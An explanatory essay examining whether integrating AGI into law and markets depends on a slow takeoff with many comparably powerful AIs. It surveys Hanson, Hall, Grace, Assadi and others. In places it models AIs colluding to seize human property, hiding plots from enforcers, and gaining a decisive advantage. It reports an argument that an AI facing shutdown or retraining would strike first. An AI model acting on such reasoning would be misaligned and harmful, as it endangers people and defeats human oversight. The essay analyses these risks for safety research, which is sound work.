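# Does integrating AGI into human law and markets depend on a slow takeoff with many AI powers?

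## What do integration, slow takeoff and multipolar takeoff mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that performs at or above human level in most kinds of cognitive work. Writers have long worried that such a system might gain great power and use it in ways that harm people. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys the many remedies proposed by then. Kaj Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, and Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville.

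One group of proposals in their survey, "integrate with society", would bring AI systems under shared law, property rights and markets, so that the systems get what they want through trade rather than force. Its best-known advocate is Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, who preferred shared law to trying to perfect the values of machines. His critics answered that the plan assumes AI power will grow slowly and be spread across many separate systems. Writers have technical terms for both conditions, but have used some of them in conflicting senses.

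### AGI, Friendly AI and integration

Much of that vocabulary comes from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom is a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI safety, co-founded the institute where Sotala worked.

AGI differs from older software in its generality. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess. When the term was new, Bostrom and Yudkowsky described AGI as the emerging name for "real" AI, and generality as what existing programs lacked. Sotala and Yampolskiy treat narrow AI and AGI as two separate categories for simplicity, but admit that the boundary may be blurred. Their scheme has no clear place for a system with expert skill in some fields and large gaps in others. They also point out that "AGI", unlike "human-level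 AI", does not imply a humanlike mind. Bostrom informally defines superintelligence, a level beyond AGI, as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

Yudkowsky himself proposed building Friendly AI, an AI whose goals are reliably good for humans, before anyone builds a powerful AI without such goals. In 2001 he defined the term as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. Some later papers use it only for the designs he advocated, in which benefiting humans is the overarching value and every other goal derives from it. Sotala and Yampolskiy adopt this narrow sense and use "safe AGI" for the wider aim of AGI that respects human values, whatever the method.

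A Friendly AI would treat people well even if nobody could punish it. Integration relies less on the AI's values and more on its legal and economic surroundings. An integrated AI might care nothing for people and still pay its debts, because other parties can punish default and because trade is the easiest way to get what it wants. J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who wrote on nanotechnology and machine ethics, agreed with Hanson that dealings between people and machines should be economic. Sotala and Yampolskiy also count as integration the inventor Ray Kurzweil's hope that a society with good values will pass them on to its machines. That idea relies on the machines' values, but the dispute over takeoff concerns legal and economic integration.

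### How fast is a fast takeoff?

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Most authors divide takeoffs into slow and fast, or soft and hard, which mean much the same, but they draw the line in very different places.

In an influential early version from 2007, *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, Bugaj and Goertzel asked how people might teach ethics to an AGI and considered three scenarios that leave different amounts of room for teaching. With capped intelligence, hardware or software limits keep the AGI at a level comparable to humans, and its education can go on much as a person's does. In a soft takeoff, the AGI may reach superintelligence, but slowly enough for people to keep interacting with it. In a hard takeoff, it passes some unknown threshold and leaps beyond human understanding, with guesses for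 how long that takes ranging from "a few milliseconds to weeks or months". Once the leap begins, people can no longer refine the AGI's ethics, so the outcome depends on what the designers put in at the start.

Sotala and Yampolskiy adopted these scenarios but changed both the time limit for a hard takeoff and what is being timed. In their version, an AGI takes effective control of the world within "a few years or less", because even a few years might leave society too little time to react. They time a rise in power that ends in control of the world, whereas Bugaj and Goertzel timed a rise in intelligence. A system that became brilliant overnight but never got out of a sealed laboratory would complete a hard takeoff in the 2007 sense but not in the later one.

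Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has three classes with dates attached. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes on chapter 4 for an online reading group, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The clock starts at human-level machine intelligence and stops at radical superintelligence. Bostrom described the speed at any moment with a simple ratio:

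Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Doubling the effort makes intelligence grow twice as fast if the difficulty stays the same, but the rate does not change if the difficulty doubles too. Bostrom expected effort to grow ever faster after the crossover, his term for the point beyond which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one.

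Some later definitions use shorter periods. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a more recent essay by Pimpale on AI and military power, defines a "fast" takeoff as one that goes from human level to strong superintelligence in hours to weeks, and a "slow" takeoff as one that takes months to years. Bostrom calls the latter a moderate takeoff.

| Author | Slow or soft | Moderate | Fast or hard | What the clock measures |
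|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugaj and Goertzel | Long enough for people to keep interacting with the AGI | No such class | Milliseconds to months | Rise in intelligence |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy | Long enough for people to keep interacting with the AGI | No such class | A few years or less | Rise to control of the world |
| Bostrom | Decades or centuries | Months or years | Minutes to days | Human level to superintelligence |
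| Pimpale | Months to years | No such class | Hours to weeks | Human level to superintelligence |

Two writers can expect exactly the same events and still disagree about whether a takeoff is slow. If a takeoff lasted two years and ended with one AI system in control of the world, Sotala and Yampolskiy would call it hard, Bostrom would call it moderate, and Pimpale would call it slow. It would probably count as soft by Bugaj and Goertzel's test, since people could go on dealing with the system for most of that time.

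For integration, a takeoff is slow if, while it is under way, people and institutions have time to notice a problem, settle on an answer and enforce it while enforcement against AI systems is still possible. Otherwise, it is fast. Legislatures often need years to pass a law, and courts need more years to settle what it means. The boundary is probably closer to Sotala and Yampolskiy's few years than to the 2007 paper's few months, though nobody has measured it, and legislators might act faster in an emergency.

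One takeoff can also change speed. Sotala and Yampolskiy call the division between soft and hard partly a false dichotomy, and describe a takeoff that looks soft for ten years, so that everyone grows complacent, and then turns hard after a breakthrough in computing hardware. They add that a takeoff could also turn hard as human bottlenecks disappear. If AI systems do half of the work of AI development instantly, the human half still takes as long as before, so the whole goes at most twice as fast. If people are needed for only 1% of the work, the whole could go about a hundred times as fast as it did when people did everything. Most of the acceleration comes at the end, so a long slow stretch is weak evidence that the rest will be slow.

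### How evenly is the power spread?

The speed of a takeoff does not determine who ends up with power. One extreme is what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. It could be a superintelligent machine that no one could thwart, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. A singleton may contain a great variety of independent agents with their own aims, as a liberal state does, and markets and private property can exist under it.

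The opposite is a multipolar outcome, in which several independent powers remain and none can dictate to the others. These powers might be states, companies or AI systems, and they need not include ordinary people.

A decisive strategic advantage, a term Bostrom introduced in *Superintelligence*, is a lead large enough to let its holder take complete control of the world. Having one does not make the holder a singleton, because the holder may decline to use it. In an online discussion of the chapter opened by Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader suggested that the United States may have had such an advantage just after the Second World War, when only it had atomic bombs. Another reader doubted this, arguing that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few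 cities would not have crippled it. The United States did not try to take control of the world. Pimpale recounts that several hawks called for a preventive war in those years and that Eisenhower recoiled from the expected number of dead.

The terms "local" and "global" takeoff describe how these outcomes come about. In a local takeoff, one project or system races ahead of the rest of the world, while in a global takeoff the whole economy speeds up together. "Foom", a word from a long debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, is slang for a fast takeoff and usually suggests a local one.

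That double meaning often causes confusion, and Sotala and Yampolskiy's definition of a hard takeoff shares it, requiring both that the rise be quick and that an AGI end up in control of the world. Yet their survey also contains two counterexamples, in which growth is fast but has many participants. Hanson suggested that AGI might lead the economy to double in months instead of years, but he pictured an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution, with no conqueror. Hall argued that an AGI would do better to specialise and trade than to spend its resources on improving itself alone. In his account, a whole community of trading AGIs could improve rapidly together and leave humans behind.

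Conversely, Kokotajlo (2019) argued in a post for the research group AI Impacts that a soft takeoff could still give one project a decisive strategic advantage. He conceded that the Industrial Revolution had turned out otherwise. Power became concentrated in leading nations, but there were always at least a few of them, and they kept one another in check.

| | Power stays spread | Power becomes concentrated |
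|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | As in the Industrial Revolution, several leading powers pull ahead and check one another. | One project builds up a lead over many years until no rival can resist it, as Kokotajlo thought possible. |
| Fast takeoff | Hanson's economy doubles every few months while many parties compete and trade. | In Yudkowsky's foom, one AI improves itself and overtakes everyone else within days or hours. |

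The two questions are separate, but their answers tend to go together. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If a takeoff lasts one week, the leader finishes while the rival is still almost half a year from starting. If it lasts ten years and proceeds evenly, the rival starts when the leader is a twentieth of the way through. Pimpale similarly argues that a fast takeoff would put the first project far ahead of all others, perhaps with technologies otherwise decades or centuries away, and that in a slow takeoff several projects might take off at the same time. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took a similar view in the discussion of Grace's post. He thought very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, and he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such changes.

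Grace's remark in the same discussion weakens the link. Before the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar pace. Fast progress in that phase would advance many projects together, and a large gap could open only once a project supplied most of its own improvements.

Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that integration requires a soft takeoff, because a small group of AGIs that quickly gained control of the world would end any gradual scheme. This nearly follows from their definition of a hard takeoff, and it does not settle whether integration could work if many rivals grew quickly. If we treat speed and spread separately, the claim is that integration can protect humans only if AI power grows slowly enough for people and institutions to respond, and stays spread widely enough that no single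 AI system or project can ignore the law.

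## What did the advocates of legal and market integration propose?

Hanson made the best-known case for integration in a short essay, "Prefer Law to Values", in October 2009. He had just attended a workshop held after the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. Most of the roughly two dozen experts at the workshop agreed that future robots, Hanson's term for AI systems of every kind, must have the right values. A few days later he asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would like. Most wanted robots that were weak, stupid, short-lived, easy to kill and without values of their own. Hanson thought both groups had overlooked the importance of law.

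### Choosing a country, choosing robots

Hanson begins with a person who has to leave home and pick another country. People in that position would ask whether they knew and liked anyone there, whether employers wanted their skills, whether good products were cheap, and whether the country kept theft and violence in check. A person choosing a place to retire would care less about the job market and just as much about the rest. Few people who had to move would look for a nation of sickly, dim inhabitants to feel superior to, or choose by reading surveys of the inhabitants' values.

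Hanson then argues that the people of a country should want immigrants who are capable and keep the law, because the natives can do business with them. He concedes that immigrants' values matter somewhat. In a democracy, many newcomers could vote away the laws that let the natives prosper, and very unhappy newcomers might revolt. Tastes have weaker effects. A newcomer who loves hiking makes the trails more crowded, while one who likes the same food as the natives makes it easier to find in local shops. Hanson thinks that peace and productivity would usually outweigh such effects.

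He applies this reasoning to robots in two stages. In the early and intermediate era, when robots are not vastly more capable than people, humans should want peaceful, law-abiding robots that are as capable as possible, since more capable partners have more to offer. Both sides need laws they accept as a good enough way to settle disputes, so that neither turns to robbery or revolution. If robots get what they want mainly through voluntary exchange, humans need not care much what the robots want, because a robot will work for pay whether it wants to collect stamps or prove theorems.

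In the later era, robots are vastly more capable than people, and humans have few skills left to sell. Like retirees, they live on what they own, and they need the robots to respect their property. Hanson claims that humans could have a long and prosperous future if the robots keep the peace among themselves by the same law that they use with humans, presumably because a law that let robots rob one class of owners would also put the robots' own property at risk. The universe would be so rich that even a retiree's income could buy humans a comfortable, though not central, place in it.

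At first, robots have a reason not to harm their human partners, because they would lose those people's work and business, but in the later era they would lose very little. Sotala and Yampolskiy illustrate the danger with the economic historian Gregory Clark's account of British horses. The number of working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924, as engines took over their jobs. Every horse could have stayed in work at some wage, but that wage would not have paid for its feed. Unlike the horses, the humans in Hanson's scenario enter the later era with land, shares and savings, so their survival depends on whether the robots respect their ownership, and hardly at all on whether anyone wants to hire them.

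One reader objected at the time that if engineers can make a robot obey the law, they can presumably give it other good values too. The objection would hold if engineers had to build obedience in, but Hanson relied on outside incentives. Outsiders can also check obedience more easily than values. A landlord knows whether an AI system has paid its rent, but can't easily tell whether it cares about human beings.

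But following the law is harder than this suggests. James Miller, an economist who discussed Hanson's proposal in his book *Singularity Rising* (2012), pointed out that legislators cannot foresee every case, and that judges need a great deal of common sense to apply the laws. He was warning about writing down moral rules for machines, but the warning applies equally to a property code, because a clever AI system could follow it to the letter while defeating its purpose.

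### Retirees and generations

Miller argued, as Sotala and Yampolskiy report, that in the later era humanity could be content with a small fraction of the world's wealth and let the AGIs have the rest. If total wealth grew a thousandfold while the human share fell from 100% to 1%, for example, humans would own ten times as much as before. They would own far less than the AGIs and have little say over the other 99%, but nobody would go hungry for lack of resources.

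Miller used an analogy with old age to explain why AGIs might leave humans even 1%. Younger people could in principle join together and take the wealth of people too old to contribute to production, but old people keep their savings in retirement. If things went well, AGIs might let humanity retire in the same way.

In his 2012 paper "Meet the New Conflict, Same as the Old Conflict", published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, Hanson likened the conflict between humans and AGIs to the conflicts over values that have often arisen between older and younger generations. He concluded that the best way to control the risk was to create a legal framework that both humans and AGIs would have an interest in upholding. This is a stricter requirement than the one in his 2009 essay, where he asked for a law that both sides find acceptable. A law that both sides accept at first can later become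 a burden to the stronger side. To last, it must still benefit the AGIs when they could overturn it.

The comparison with generations has some force, because every generation hands over power to successors whose values it did not choose. But the young have reasons to respect the old that an AI system may lack. Many of them love their parents, and nearly all expect to grow old and need the same protection. An AI system has a similar motive only if it expects newer systems to overtake it. The young also could not easily seize everything the old have, because they cannot copy themselves and would struggle to organise without the old noticing.

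### Hall's universal rules and the case for trade

Hall reached similar conclusions by a different argument. In *Ethics for Machines* (2000), he warned against writing special protections for humans into a machine's basic programming, because machines smarter than people would find the loopholes, reinterpret the instructions or reprogram themselves. He thought that only a universal ethics, as valuable to the machines as to humans, would last. In his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, he put this in economic terms and called for "universal rules of property and reciprocity" (quoted in Sotala and Yampolskiy).

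Hall asked more of the machines than Hanson did. In the 2000 essay he compared them to corporations, which often influence the laws they are supposed to obey. He also said that people would judge a neighbour harshly if obeying the law was the neighbour's only moral principle. He therefore wanted machines to have a conscience, meaning a faculty for learning moral rules and following them even against self-interest. Such rules help when each party does best by cheating but everyone does worse if all of them cheat. Hall expected AI systems to develop consciences eventually without human help, but only after many societies of AIs had ruined themselves by fighting, and he did not want to wait for that.

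Hall's economic argument concerns what a self-interested AI would do with its resources. He presented it in 2008 as "Engineering Utopia", at AGI-08's *Workshop on the Sociocultural, Ethical and Futurological Implications of Artificial General Intelligence*, and restated it in February 2009 in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*. He was answering the fear of an overnight takeoff by a single machine.

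He started by estimating how many people were already improving AI. About 1% of Americans were scientists or engineers, and perhaps 1% of those worked in fields related to cognitive science, which gave 30,000 people. He assumed that together they improved AI as fast as Moore's Law improved computers. In Hall's earlier formulation of that trend, the processing power available for a given price grows by a factor of 1.5 a year. One researcher's contribution then comes to about 0.00002 a year:

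0.5 / 30,000 ≈ 0.00002, or 0.002%

An AI as able as one researcher, working only on itself, would therefore improve by about 0.002% a year. If it took a job and spent its pay on new hardware, it would benefit from the industry's progress of about 50% a year. Hall thought such an AI would do much better to hire itself out as an accountant. He allowed that the workforce estimate might be a hundred times too high, so that 300 people sufficed. Even then, a lone AI would improve by only about 0.2% a year, far less than the industry.

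Hall argued that as the AI became more capable, the level of capability it needed to do better by working alone would also rise. Once human-level AI is cheap, other firms will use it in research as well, and their products will improve faster too. An AI that gets better at designing chips will find that Intel has also improved, so it should still buy from Intel.

Hall did not infer from this that progress would be slow. He imagined the 30,000 researchers resigning and their salaries paying for computers to run 30,000 AI copies in their place. As hardware and software improved, the copies' output would a little more than triple each year, and after ten years they would do the work of about 5 billion people. He regarded this as an upper limit, because some components would improve more slowly and hold the rest back, and because the whole profession would not actually resign.

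Hall's calculation supports the claim that an ordinary AI among many would rather buy improvements than make them all itself. It is weaker support for integration, because he compared trading with working alone and not with large-scale theft. He mentioned AIs that run on stolen computers only to say that they could hardly spend more than a tenth of their resources on basic research. He also assumed that his AI would start at the level of one human researcher, and he thought that stories of overnight takeoff got their result by assuming superhuman ability at the start. A reader of the Foresight Institute essay objected that a machine with human-level computing power would already have enormous advantages in arithmetic and memory. If the first AGI could do the work of 30,000 researchers, it could match the whole field alone, and Hall's reason for expecting it to trade would largely disappear.

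### Taxes, compulsory safeguards and mixed strategies

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave governments a much larger role. In his book *Robot* (1999), he expected that more efficient robots would squeeze humans out of existence if governments did nothing. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he suggested in the book that taxation could support human populations for a long time, and that laws could require every AGI to be programmed to be safe and subservient to human wishes.

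Under Hanson's property rights alone, a person who enters the later era with no savings and no saleable skills has nothing to live on. Moravec's tax on the robots' output could support that person as well as the wealthy. But the robots would have to hand over part of what they produce every year, whereas under property law they would only have to leave other people's holdings alone. The tax also requires a government that can collect from taxpayers more capable than itself.

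Hall doubted that the arrangement would last. He associated plans like Moravec's with the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people choosing a society's rules without knowing their own place in it would make the worst place as good as possible. Hall replied that this would be sensible if an enemy assigned the places, but Rawls assumed that chance would. Hall predicted that superintelligent machines would quickly discard theories "both flawed and obviously rigged for our benefit". This prediction is less secure than his criticism of Rawls, since a robot might pay a tax without accepting any philosophical defence of it, as people do now.

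Integration was attractive partly because, in Hanson's scheme, it was meant to work whatever the robots valued. Moravec's second remedy, a law requiring safe and subservient programming, can succeed only if engineers know how to write such programming, which is close to the problem that Yudkowsky wanted to solve with Friendly AI. Once one developer found a method, the law would help by making every other developer use it.

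In his 2001 paper "Friendly Superintelligence", Anders Sandberg thought it a mistake to rely on legal and economic controls alone, but believed that including them would make a strategy more robust. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that even in a soft takeoff, AGIs would eventually become too powerful for humans and narrow AI to enforce the law against them. Some of the enforcers would therefore have to be AGIs that reliably shared human values. Anyone who could build those would already have solved most of the problem, so Sotala and Yampolskiy recommend working on safe designs first.

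That argument is decisive only if the enforcers must be benevolent. Hanson was counting on AI systems to uphold the law because it protected them too, and a police force of selfish robots might be enough if each had property to lose. Sandberg's position has the advantage of not requiring a choice between safe design and a legal order. Safe designs would make the law easier to enforce, and the law would give some protection if a design turned out to be less safe than its makers believed.

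### What the proposals assume about AI power

Some advocates stated their assumptions more openly than others. In the table, the entries for Miller, for Moravec and for Hanson's 2012 paper follow Sotala and Yampolskiy's summaries.

| Proposal | Number of AI systems | Power relative to humans | Pace of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 2009 | Many: implied, since robots must keep the peace among themselves | Stated: not vastly greater at first, vastly greater later | Gradual: implied by the early era of partnership, with no dates |
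| Hanson, 2012 | Many: implied by the comparison with generations | No level given, but both sides must gain from the law | Slow enough to create a legal framework: implied |
| Miller, 2012 | Many: implied by the comparison with the young | Enough to take human wealth: implied | Not given |
| Hall, 2000 | Many: stated | Stated: human level first, then far above it | Stated: computing power for a given price grows 1.5 times a year |
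| Hall, Foresight Institute essay, 2009 | A market with many participants: stated | Stated: each AI starts as the equal of one human | Stated: at most a little more than tripling each year |
| Moravec, 1999 | Many: implied by competition with humans | More efficient than humans: stated. Still weak enough to tax: implied | Slow enough for governments to act: implied |

Sandberg's advice doesn't assume a particular number of AI systems or speed of takeoff, because he recommended law as one safeguard among several. If one system took over quickly, the legal part of his strategy would fail, but the other parts might still work.

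Of the others, Hall did the most to defend his assumption about pace. Hanson did not defend his in "Prefer Law to Values", perhaps because he had already done so elsewhere. Yudkowsky commented under Hall's 2009 essay that he and Hanson had discussed the matter at great length. A reader unaware of that debate could easily take Hanson's essay as advice for any future with powerful AI, but it doesn't address the case of a robot without peers, or of one that becomes vastly more capable than people before they have agreed on a law with it.

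## Why does integration need many AI systems of comparable power?

A court order depends on people to enforce it. If a rich company refuses to pay a debt, a bailiff comes, backed by the police, the army and millions of taxpayers who would rather fund both than live without them. The company gives in because these people together are stronger than it is and want debtors to pay. Their motives are partly selfish, since they own their houses and savings under the same rules.

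In Hanson's later era, when AI systems far outstrip people, only other AI systems can enforce the law against an AI. They will do so only if they are strong enough together to defeat the lawbreaker, and if their own property depends on the rules it broke.

### Law as a standing alliance

Katja Grace, a founder of AI Impacts, at first thought that law would protect humans only while AI systems were about as weak as humans. She partly changed her mind after considering what law does for people now. In a group without law, the strongest coalition takes what it likes, and fighting continues because whoever is on top gains by stealing. Law stops this when nearly everyone commits in advance to side with any victim, so that anyone strong enough to rob a neighbour faces a far stronger alliance.

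The alliance breaks if members who hold most of the power agree to rob somebody. Majorities could do this today but seldom do, and Grace looked for explanations that would apply to any agent, whether or not it was kind. Plotters need a majority, so they have to approach many recruits, any of whom can report them. Recruits who keep quiet risk punishment too. As the plot grows, somebody is more likely to notice it, and the rest of society takes it more seriously. Even a successful plot would leave its members worried, because the next plotters would find recruits more easily, and many members of the first majority could be their victims.

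Humans also hold back out of empathy, which an AI may lack. To judge how much empathy matters, Grace suggested looking at people whom most others would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. She thought they usually fare much better than they would without law, but admitted she had not studied the question closely.

An agent stronger than everyone else combined can ignore the alliance. Even without such an agent, the danger grows as power becomes concentrated in fewer agents. Three AIs that together held half the world's power could plan a coup in one conversation, while millions of weaker ones would struggle to keep the plan secret. But Grace pointed out that a wide gap in power between AIs and humans need not weaken the alliance. If there are many strong agents and each relies on the law, it matters little that many others are powerless.

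### An illustrative example with ten AIs

The figures in this example are invented, and wealth stands for power as well. Ten AIs own 9% of the world's wealth each, and humans own the remaining 10%. If the AIs seize the human share and divide it equally, each gains 1 percentage point. Each also puts its own 9 points at risk, because the seizure might cause the whole property system to unravel. Call the chance of that *p*, and suppose that an AI would then lose everything it had before but keep what it took from humans. On average, the seizure pays only if the gain exceeds the expected loss:

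1 > 9 × *p*, which means *p* < 1/9, or about 11%

If the AI would lose the loot as well, the limit is 10%.

If humans instead own only 1%, each AI owns 9.9% and would gain 0.1 percentage points by seizing the humans' share. Seizure is then no longer worthwhile once the chance of unravelling exceeds 0.1/9.9, or about 1%. In this one respect, humans are safer when they own less, because AIs have less to gain by taking it.

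| Human share of wealth | Each of ten AIs owns | Each AI's gain from seizure | Seizure stops paying when the chance of unravelling exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 1 point | about 11% |
| 1% | 9.9% | 0.1 points | about 1% |
| 0.1% | 9.99% | 0.01 points | about 0.1% |

The limit depends only on the human share. If humans own a fraction *h* and *n* equal AIs own the rest, each AI stands to gain *h*/*n* and lose (1 − *h*)/*n*, so the break-even chance is *h*/(1 − *h*). The number of AIs still matters because it affects how likely the system is to unravel.

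Suppose instead that one AI owns 60%, nine small ones share 30%, and humans own 10%. The large AI can take the human share even if the others object. It is strong enough to keep its own 60% even if every property rule collapsed, so it has almost no chance of losing anything and no longer has that reason for restraint. A very fast takeoff is one way such an AI might arise.

The AIs therefore have to be comparable in power to one another, but they need not be comparable to humans. The calculation in the example would not change if the humans had no weapons, votes or useful skills. The AIs also don't have to be equal. One might own 20% and another 2%, as long as no single AI, and no group small enough to plot safely, outweighs the rest.

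Fear of being robbed next would deter an AI that doesn't mind gambling only if robbery destroys wealth as well as moving it around. Suppose ten AIs have robbed humans and each holds 10% of all wealth. They then draw lots to rob one AI and divide its share among the other nine. Each AI has a one-in-ten chance of losing 10 percentage points and a nine-in-ten chance of gaining about 1.1, so on average it loses nothing. Robbery probably would destroy wealth, since fighting wrecks factories and data centres, and owners who expect robbery stop investing.

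Enforcement also takes resources, and every AI would prefer to leave it to the others, so an alliance can fail because each member waits for the rest to act. Human societies deal with this by paying police out of taxes and punishing people who hide criminals. AI systems would need some equivalent.

### Could AIs rob humans and nobody else?

The AIs might treat humans as a special case, so that seizing human property would alarm no one else. Grace thought the main danger was an obvious dividing line in society. If everyone expects everyone else to side with the AIs against the humans, nobody has to recruit plotters in secret. Others also have less fear of being next, because no other line is as clear as the one between humans and machines, so the robbery looks like a single exception. She therefore hoped for a great variety of AI systems, for mixtures of human and machine, and for trade and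 friendship between them. She thought it would be terrible to give humans and AIs different laws from the start.

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, is more confident that the fear would spread from humans to AIs. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he argues for giving AI systems the right to earn wages, make contracts and own whatever a human can own, once their goals stay fairly constant from one situation to the next. He does not assume that humans will have any work to offer. He thinks they could live on rent and dividends, and that AIs would leave them alone because robbing them might damage capital markets in general.

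Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose property he values at about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states have enough votes to change the constitution and enough soldiers to win a war, so they could take it all and share it out. He argues that they don't because everyone else in the country would realise they might be next, and would have less reason to work or invest. He also cites the Bolsheviks, who confiscated almost all of Russia's land and factories after 1917. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

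Losses on that scale would deter almost any AI. But the Bolsheviks took property from people who were running the economy, so we can learn little from the collapse about a robbery limited to one class that produces nothing. Filan raised a similar doubt about Alaska. Americans can easily imagine being Alaskans, and the Alaskans would fight back. An AI in the year 2100 might not sympathise with humans in that way, and could favour a rule that takes all property from anyone who no longer produces anything, which would include humans but not working AIs.

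Assadi answered that newer systems will eventually replace even the AIs that are useful today, leaving them with savings and no job, like humans. An AI that expects this has good reason to oppose a rule that lets others rob those who are no longer useful. AIs that never expect to become obsolete may employ or trade with others that do, so the alarm such a rule causes among those others could hurt them too.

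His answer works best if AI keeps improving. Filan thought AI designs might one day reach a limit, after which the best AIs would have no successors to fear. Assadi thought that limit was far off, and added that even then, changing fashions and methods of organisation could make an AI obsolete. AIs might also stay useful through upgrades. When Assadi asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too, Filan replied that engineers can design machines to be easy to improve, but nobody designed the human brain that way. Filan's point seems stronger, because an AI that can replace its own parts has less reason to expect to end up like a retired human.

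Filan then imagined that the strongest AIs made up 60% of the workforce and weaker ones 40%, with humans contributing nothing. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might go on strike if the strong ones robbed humans. This could restrain even a dominant group, but only while it needed the others' labour. Filan objected that the strong AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, a motive that a conqueror of Alaska would not have. Assadi suggested that the weaker AIs could wreck their own hardware first, and that an economy might always need small, cheap systems for repetitive work. They did not settle whether owners could protect valuable computers against such sabotage.

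### Better coordination and the lessons of conquest

Grace's plotters struggle because they cannot trust their recruits, but AIs might trust each other more easily. Filan noted that engineers can log an AI's training data and examine its network far more closely than anyone can examine a brain. An AI might also run an accurate simulation of another. Assadi agreed that this would be useful, for example to test in a thousand scenarios whether a business partner would commit fraud. If AIs could do this but humans could not, the AIs might build a system of cooperation that excluded humans, much as people exclude ants from theirs.

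Assadi replied that people do not trade with ants because ants cannot understand an offer. A beach ice cream seller may never understand how Amazon works, but Amazon does not take his stall, because both developed under the same property system. Assadi also thought that AIs with a new way to coordinate would worry about later AIs that had a better way.

Filan challenged this last claim with the example of pigs. If fear of stronger successors makes agents treat the weak well, he argued, people who expect powerful AI should stop eating animals. Assadi replied that most people have never considered the matter, whereas every AI will know that more AIs are coming. Filan answered that vegetarians are still a minority among the people he knows who work on AI risk. That is only his impression, but it counts against Assadi's reply because these people have thought about stronger successors.

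Better inspection could also help the enforcers. An AI that can prove to fellow plotters that it will join them can probably also prove to the police that it has joined no plot. This makes plots harder to hide if the police have the right to demand such proof. Otherwise, AIs can use inspection to trust each other while refusing it to the police.

Critics often cite what happened when people with better technology met people with worse. Assadi thinks they exaggerate how often the weaker side lost everything. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule in India. He accepts that the outcome was much worse in Tasmania, where British settlers took the island and destroyed most of its Aboriginal population. He stresses that the Tasmanians had lived in isolation for some 10,000 years, had lost many technologies, and had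 no government with which the settlers could negotiate. They had also never shared a property system with the British. He expects that humans and AIs would already share one before the gap between them grew that wide.

The Cherokee of Georgia had come closer to integration. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which needed perhaps a tenth of their land, and to give up the rest in partly forced sales. The Cherokee adopted modern farming and a government like the American one. White settlers moved onto their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson then broke the agreements and took it. Assadi calls this unjust and also irrational, because tribes farther west learned that they could not trust the United States.

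Both cases count against Assadi more than he allows. The robbery did not unravel the robbers' own property system. Americans kept buying and selling land among themselves after driving out the Cherokee, and so did the settlers in Tasmania. Everyone could see who belonged to which group, so few settlers had reason to fear being next. In the ten-AI example's terms, the chance of unravelling was close to zero. This fits Grace's warning about dividing lines and suggests that a shared property system protects the weaker side only if the stronger side regards it as a full participant.

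Having many AIs also makes it more likely that at least one will try to rob humans. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of trying, even though robbery was irrational for all of them. With 100 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would try is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Little harm would follow if the other AIs punished the first thief, but if they let it succeed, they would have less reason to hold back themselves. Assadi hoped that AIs would police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers on Cherokee land. Filan pointed out that the country could hardly have policed Jackson, its president.

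Assadi put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not. He said his proposal could not deal with a single AI, or "a well-coordinated society of AIs", that quickly outgrew the rest of the economy and no longer depended on it.

### What happens with only two parties?

The best-known formal model of the subject is in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. It treats all humans as one player and all AIs as another, so it leaves out the alliance. It starts from current law, under which an AI is the property of the company that made it. If the AI's goals differ from the company's, the company will want to shut it down or retrain it. The AI can foresee this and has reason to strike first, which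 gives humans a further reason to act quickly.

Each side can either attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. Salib and Goldstein chose the payoffs for illustration, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

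Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side stays peaceful. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

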